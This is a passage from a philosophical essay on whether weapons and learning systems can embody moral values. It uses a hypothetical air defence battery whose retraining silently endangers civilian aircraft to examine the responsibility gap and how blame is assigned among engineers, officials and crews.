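They distinguish being the source of an evil from being responsible for it, and do not conclude that anyone should blame the program. They treat morality as a threshold, so that an agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. Engineers could write such a threshold for an air defence battery, such as never firing at an airliner. But a battery that saved thousands of people and made one such mistake would then be evil, which is a poor guide to whether a city should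 keep it.

Whether something is an agent depends on what the observer can see, which Floridi and Sanders call the *level of abstraction*. They illustrate this with a machine for playing noughts and crosses that the computer scientist Donald Michie described in 1961. It had about 300 matchboxes, one for each position in the game, holding coloured beads that stood for possible moves. The operator drew a bead at random to choose a move. After a loss, the operator removed a bead for each move the machine had made, and after a win added more beads of the same colours. If a box held two beads for a losing move and four for others, one loss would cut the chance of repeating that move from a third to a fifth. Someone who watches many games sees a machine that learns, but someone who can look inside the boxes sees a fixed procedure for adding and removing beads, so at that level the machine is not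 adaptable and not an agent.

A learning air defence could likewise be an agent to its crew, who see only a screen, but not to the engineers, who can read its code. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* uses this difference against Floridi and Sanders. It argues that if a table the program cannot modify controls its behaviour, then the program is not a moral agent from the designer's point of view, and the designer bears full responsibility for what it does. The designer's view seems right for questions of blame, because an army should not be able to change who is responsible by keeping its code secret. But the designer should not bear full responsibility, since somebody else decides where to put the weapon and when to switch it on.

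A defender of Floridi and Sanders could answer that a scientist who could see every cell in a person's brain might also find only a procedure. The philosopher Deborah Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), explains why she thinks people are different. On the traditional account of moral agency, an action needs five things:

- an internal mental state, which includes beliefs, desires and an intention to act
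- an outward movement or event
- a causal link from the mental state to the event
- an effect on the world
- someone whom the effect can help or harm

Computers can meet every condition except the one about mental states. Intention matters most to Johnson because she thinks it comes from freedom. Suppose John and Jack have the same beliefs and desires about Mary, and each has a gun within reach. John shoots her and Jack does not. The difference is that John formed an intention to shoot.

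Some computer systems are not fully predictable either, and Johnson considers whether this could amount to freedom. She replies that we have no way of knowing whether their unpredictability resembles ours in the relevant way. That is a reason for doubt, but she concludes that computers can *never* be moral agents, which is a much stronger claim than her argument supports. Moor disputes that freedom is required at all. A chess program plays well without consciousness or free will, and he thinks a machine could likewise make good ethical decisions without them. But everyone agrees on what counts as winning at chess, which is not true of making a good ethical decision. Johnson is also asking who can be blamed for a decision, which is a separate question from whether the decision is good.

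In the more useful half of her paper, Johnson argues that computers are moral entities, though not agents, because designers have set them up to behave in certain ways and users set them going. Her example is a landmine that kills a child years after a battle. Neither its designer nor the soldier who buried it meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded. She thinks designer, artefact and user all belong in the moral assessment. This also applies to programs that learn, since they learn in the way people programmed them to. If the makers of such a program cannot predict what it will do, they are taking a risk with other people's safety.

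Peterson and Spahn, arguing against Verbeek rather than Floridi and Sanders, deny that an artefact can even be part of a moral agent. They observe that it would be absurd to hold the bomb responsible for the 2010 suicide attack on the Moscow metro, which killed 39 people. They also reject Verbeek's idea that technologies have intentions because they steer people's behaviour. A path through an Alpine valley steers walkers but intends nothing. They describe technologies as passive and their designers as active. Their description is convincing for a path or a bomb, but less so for a battery that selects a target and fires while its crew watches. Floridi and Sanders could agree that the battery has no intentions, since their definition does not require any.

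Van de Poel takes a position between these views. He accepts that artificial agents can embody values, because people design them, but denies that they can *embed* values in anything else, because embedding requires intentions. Suppose an air defence program generates a new firing rule and sends it to the other batteries, where it protects airliners better than the old one. On van de Poel's account, the rule does not yet embody passenger safety, because no person designed it for that purpose. It does once officers study it and adopt it to protect passengers. This account keeps people in charge of which values enter a weapon, but it has the same odd result as the case of the copied interceptor, since two identical rules can embody different values only because of who wrote them.

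None of these philosophers argues that a battery should be punished. Floridi and Sanders have a useful way to describe harm that has no human culprit, but calling the battery a "moral agent" is risky because most people will assume that a moral agent can be guilty.

### How retraining can remove a value

A system that adapts can lose the value its designers gave it. Van de Poel calls this *disembodying* a value, and it can happen without anyone deciding to give the value up.

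Suppose engineers build a battery to protect a city from attack drones without endangering nearby light aircraft. The software estimates the probability that a slow object is a drone, and the battery fires only if it is above 75 per cent. In peacetime, one slow object in 1,000 is a drone. To reach 75 per cent, the software therefore needs radar evidence about 3,000 times more likely to come from a drone than from a light aircraft (999 × 0.75/0.25 = 2,997).

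Then a war begins, and the government closes the airspace to civilians. Soon half of the slow objects in it are drones. Engineers retrain the software on the new threat data, and it learns this proportion along with the shapes and speeds of the enemy's latest drones. Evidence that favours a drone by only three to one is now enough, which is reasonable while the airspace is closed.

After the war, the light aircraft return, but the software is still set to assume that half of all slow objects are drones. If the radar evidence favours a drone by nine to one, the software reports a probability of 90 per cent (9/10) and the battery fires. The true probability is less than 1 per cent (9/1,008). The threshold is still 75 per cent, and nobody has decided that the lives of private pilots matter less. But the battery no longer protects them when its crew uses it properly, so on van de Poel's account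 it has stopped embodying their safety.

A value can also disappear when the world changes but the software doesn't. Moor imagines a program, which he calls the "Goodman agent" after the philosopher Nelson Goodman, that stores years as two digits. It works well through 1999 but then treats 2000 as earlier than 1999. An air defence that nobody retrained could fail in a similar way because it might not recognise new drones, so freezing its software would not always preserve its values.

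Van de Poel suggests restricting how a system can adapt, monitoring what it does, and preventing it from changing some of its rules. Locking the threshold would not have helped here, because the mistake was in the probability that the software compared with it. A better safeguard would be to replay old recordings of light aircraft after every update and count how many the battery would have shot at. Someone would have to run that test every morning if the battery retrained itself nightly.

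### Sharing human values or acting in line with them

Designers might hope to avoid such failures by building a machine that cared about pilots and so would notice when conditions in the sky had changed. Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) consider this option in *Acceptable Misalignment* for robots that keep learning new skills after people start using them. They distinguish machines that would share human values, because they were moral agents themselves, from machines that would only act in line with values people had taught them or written into their code.

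They doubt that anyone can build the first kind. The philosopher Kenneth Himma argued in 2009 that an artificial moral agent would need something like consciousness, and there is no agreed account of what consciousness is. They also question whether people should create such a being and then use it as a tool. Even if engineers succeeded, a machine that chose its own values might not choose ours. This last objection is the most serious for a weapon, because an army that wanted a battery to value life would have to accept that it might disagree with the army about whose lives to protect.

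Another argument is that a machine without feelings could not hold any values, because one has to have felt something to see why pain matters. On this view, a program could only store "pain" as an item on a list, with a number for its importance. Moor suggests that a robot could instead infer human needs from a database of needs and the behaviour that reveals them. That might let it predict suffering accurately, but it does not show that the robot would care. However, a surgeon who had never felt physical pain could still care about sparing patients from it, so a person can value the absence of a feeling they have never had. It is much harder to say whether a being with no feelings at all could care about anything, and no test of a weapon's behaviour would settle it.

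The alternative is a machine that acts in line with human values without holding them. Van Lier and colleagues list four difficulties with this, drawing on work by Iason Gabriel in 2020 and by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues in 2025. Someone must have the authority to choose the values. A short list of values leaves too much open to interpretation, while a long one will contain conflicts. Values change over time. Engineers may be unable to teach a machine all the exceptions and background assumptions that people take for granted. Van Lier and colleagues conclude that full alignment is impossible and that some incidents will always occur.

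They therefore want designers to ask when the remaining risk is acceptable, and they answer that it must be limited, justified and open to reassessment. They compare this with a playground, where children will sometimes fall but builders can lower the climbing frames and soften the ground. For the battery, a limit might be an automatic ban on firing in civilian air corridors. Justifying the risk would mean comparing the drones the battery stops with the aircraft it endangers, and the end of the war would be a reason to compare them again.

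This advice is sensible, but it is harder to apply to a weapon than to a playground. The children who might fall from a climbing frame are the same ones who enjoy it, and their parents can take them home. The people in a light aircraft may live in another city and get nothing from the battery, so they may not accept a risk that is acceptable to the people the battery protects.

### Who gets an excuse

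Pitt worries that if people say a weapon has values, they will blame the weapon for what they did with it. He thinks a machine never makes anyone do anything, so a person who fires a gun cannot pass the responsibility to the gun. In the Dutch experiment with the drone near Mosul, civilians did blame the drone more when it was autonomous, but that does not show they blamed its makers less.

Miller answers that the charge "cuts both ways", because arms companies and dealers escape blame by claiming they only supply neutral tools. His most extreme example is Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who presented himself at the Nuremberg trials as a technician with no interest in politics. Speer later wrote that he had exploited engineers' devotion to their work, and that "what seems to be the moral neutrality of technology" had left them without scruples. Miller fears that engineers who believe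 technology is neutral will leave all moral questions to users.

Pitt could reply that Speer was abusing the neutrality thesis. If only people have values, engineers have them too and are responsible for what they choose to build. That is correct, so neither theory excuses anyone by itself. An excuse requires a further, mistaken inference, either that a weapon is to blame because it has values or that its makers are not to blame because it is neutral. Miller's point is about which of these mistakes people actually make, and he is probably right that in the arms trade the appeal to neutrality is more tempting.

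Heyndels is more explicit about who is to blame. He holds that an artefact's values come from what people intended, or from their culpable failure to notice whom it would harm. Saying that a weapon embodies a value should therefore remind its makers that they answer for it. Not knowing about a harm is sometimes an excuse, but people who create a new technology for many users have a heavy duty to find out what it might do.

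### A shot that broke no rules

To test these answers, suppose the retrained battery shoots down a light aircraft after the war and kills the four people on board. The engineers had retrained it on the data their contract specified, and it had passed the defence ministry's acceptance test, which used more data from the war. The ministry had bought the update through its normal procedure. The crew fired because the screen showed 90 per cent and their orders were to fire above 75. Each group can truthfully say that it followed the rules, and the crews of the *Vincennes* and of the Patriot that hit the Tornado could say the same.

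The philosopher Andreas Matthias describes cases like this as a "responsibility gap". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, he argues that the less people can control a complex technology, the less others can reasonably hold them responsible for it. Nobody misused the battery, so someone who looked only for misuse of a neutral tool would also find no culprit.

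Johnson would object that the engineers, the ministry and the crew all contributed to the shot, and that not understanding the software does not excuse people who chose to rely on it. This stops all three from blaming the battery, but it doesn't help an investigator divide the blame between them. Heyndels's idea of culpable ignorance is more helpful because it focuses on what each group knew and should have found out. The engineers knew that their data came from a closed airspace, but not that the battery would stay in service once civilians were flying again. The ministry knew they were, but didn't know that the software was built for airspace without them. The crew knew only what was on the screen and had seconds to act.

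Miller offers a standard for what they should have done. Judges once decided sprint races by eye, but soon after photo-finish cameras became available, judges were required to use them. He argues that when a precaution becomes feasible, it may become part of the minimum that a responsible person must do. Replaying old recordings of light aircraft would have revealed the fault with little effort, so somebody should have done it.

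The officials who wrote the acceptance test are the most to blame, since it was their job to know the conditions in which the battery would work. The engineers deserve some blame because they could have put a warning in the manual. The crew deserve little or none, because they were following a rule they had no reason to doubt and no time to check. The officials cannot use that excuse, since they wrote the rule. Responsibility can therefore be assigned in this case, even though two offices each had half of the information.

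If everyone had made the proper checks and the software had still misidentified a very unusual aircraft, perhaps nobody would deserve blame, and Floridi and Sanders's description of an evil without a guilty party would fit. The government would still owe the families compensation, because it had put their relatives at risk to protect other people. It would also have to repair the battery or switch it off.

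Even if a weapon held values of its own, the people behind it would still share the blame for what it did. A commander who gives a rifle to a soldier he knows to be reckless is partly to blame for what the soldier does with it, although the soldier has values and makes his own choices. The makers of such a weapon would have more to answer for than the commander, because they would have created the agent making the choices as well as armed it.
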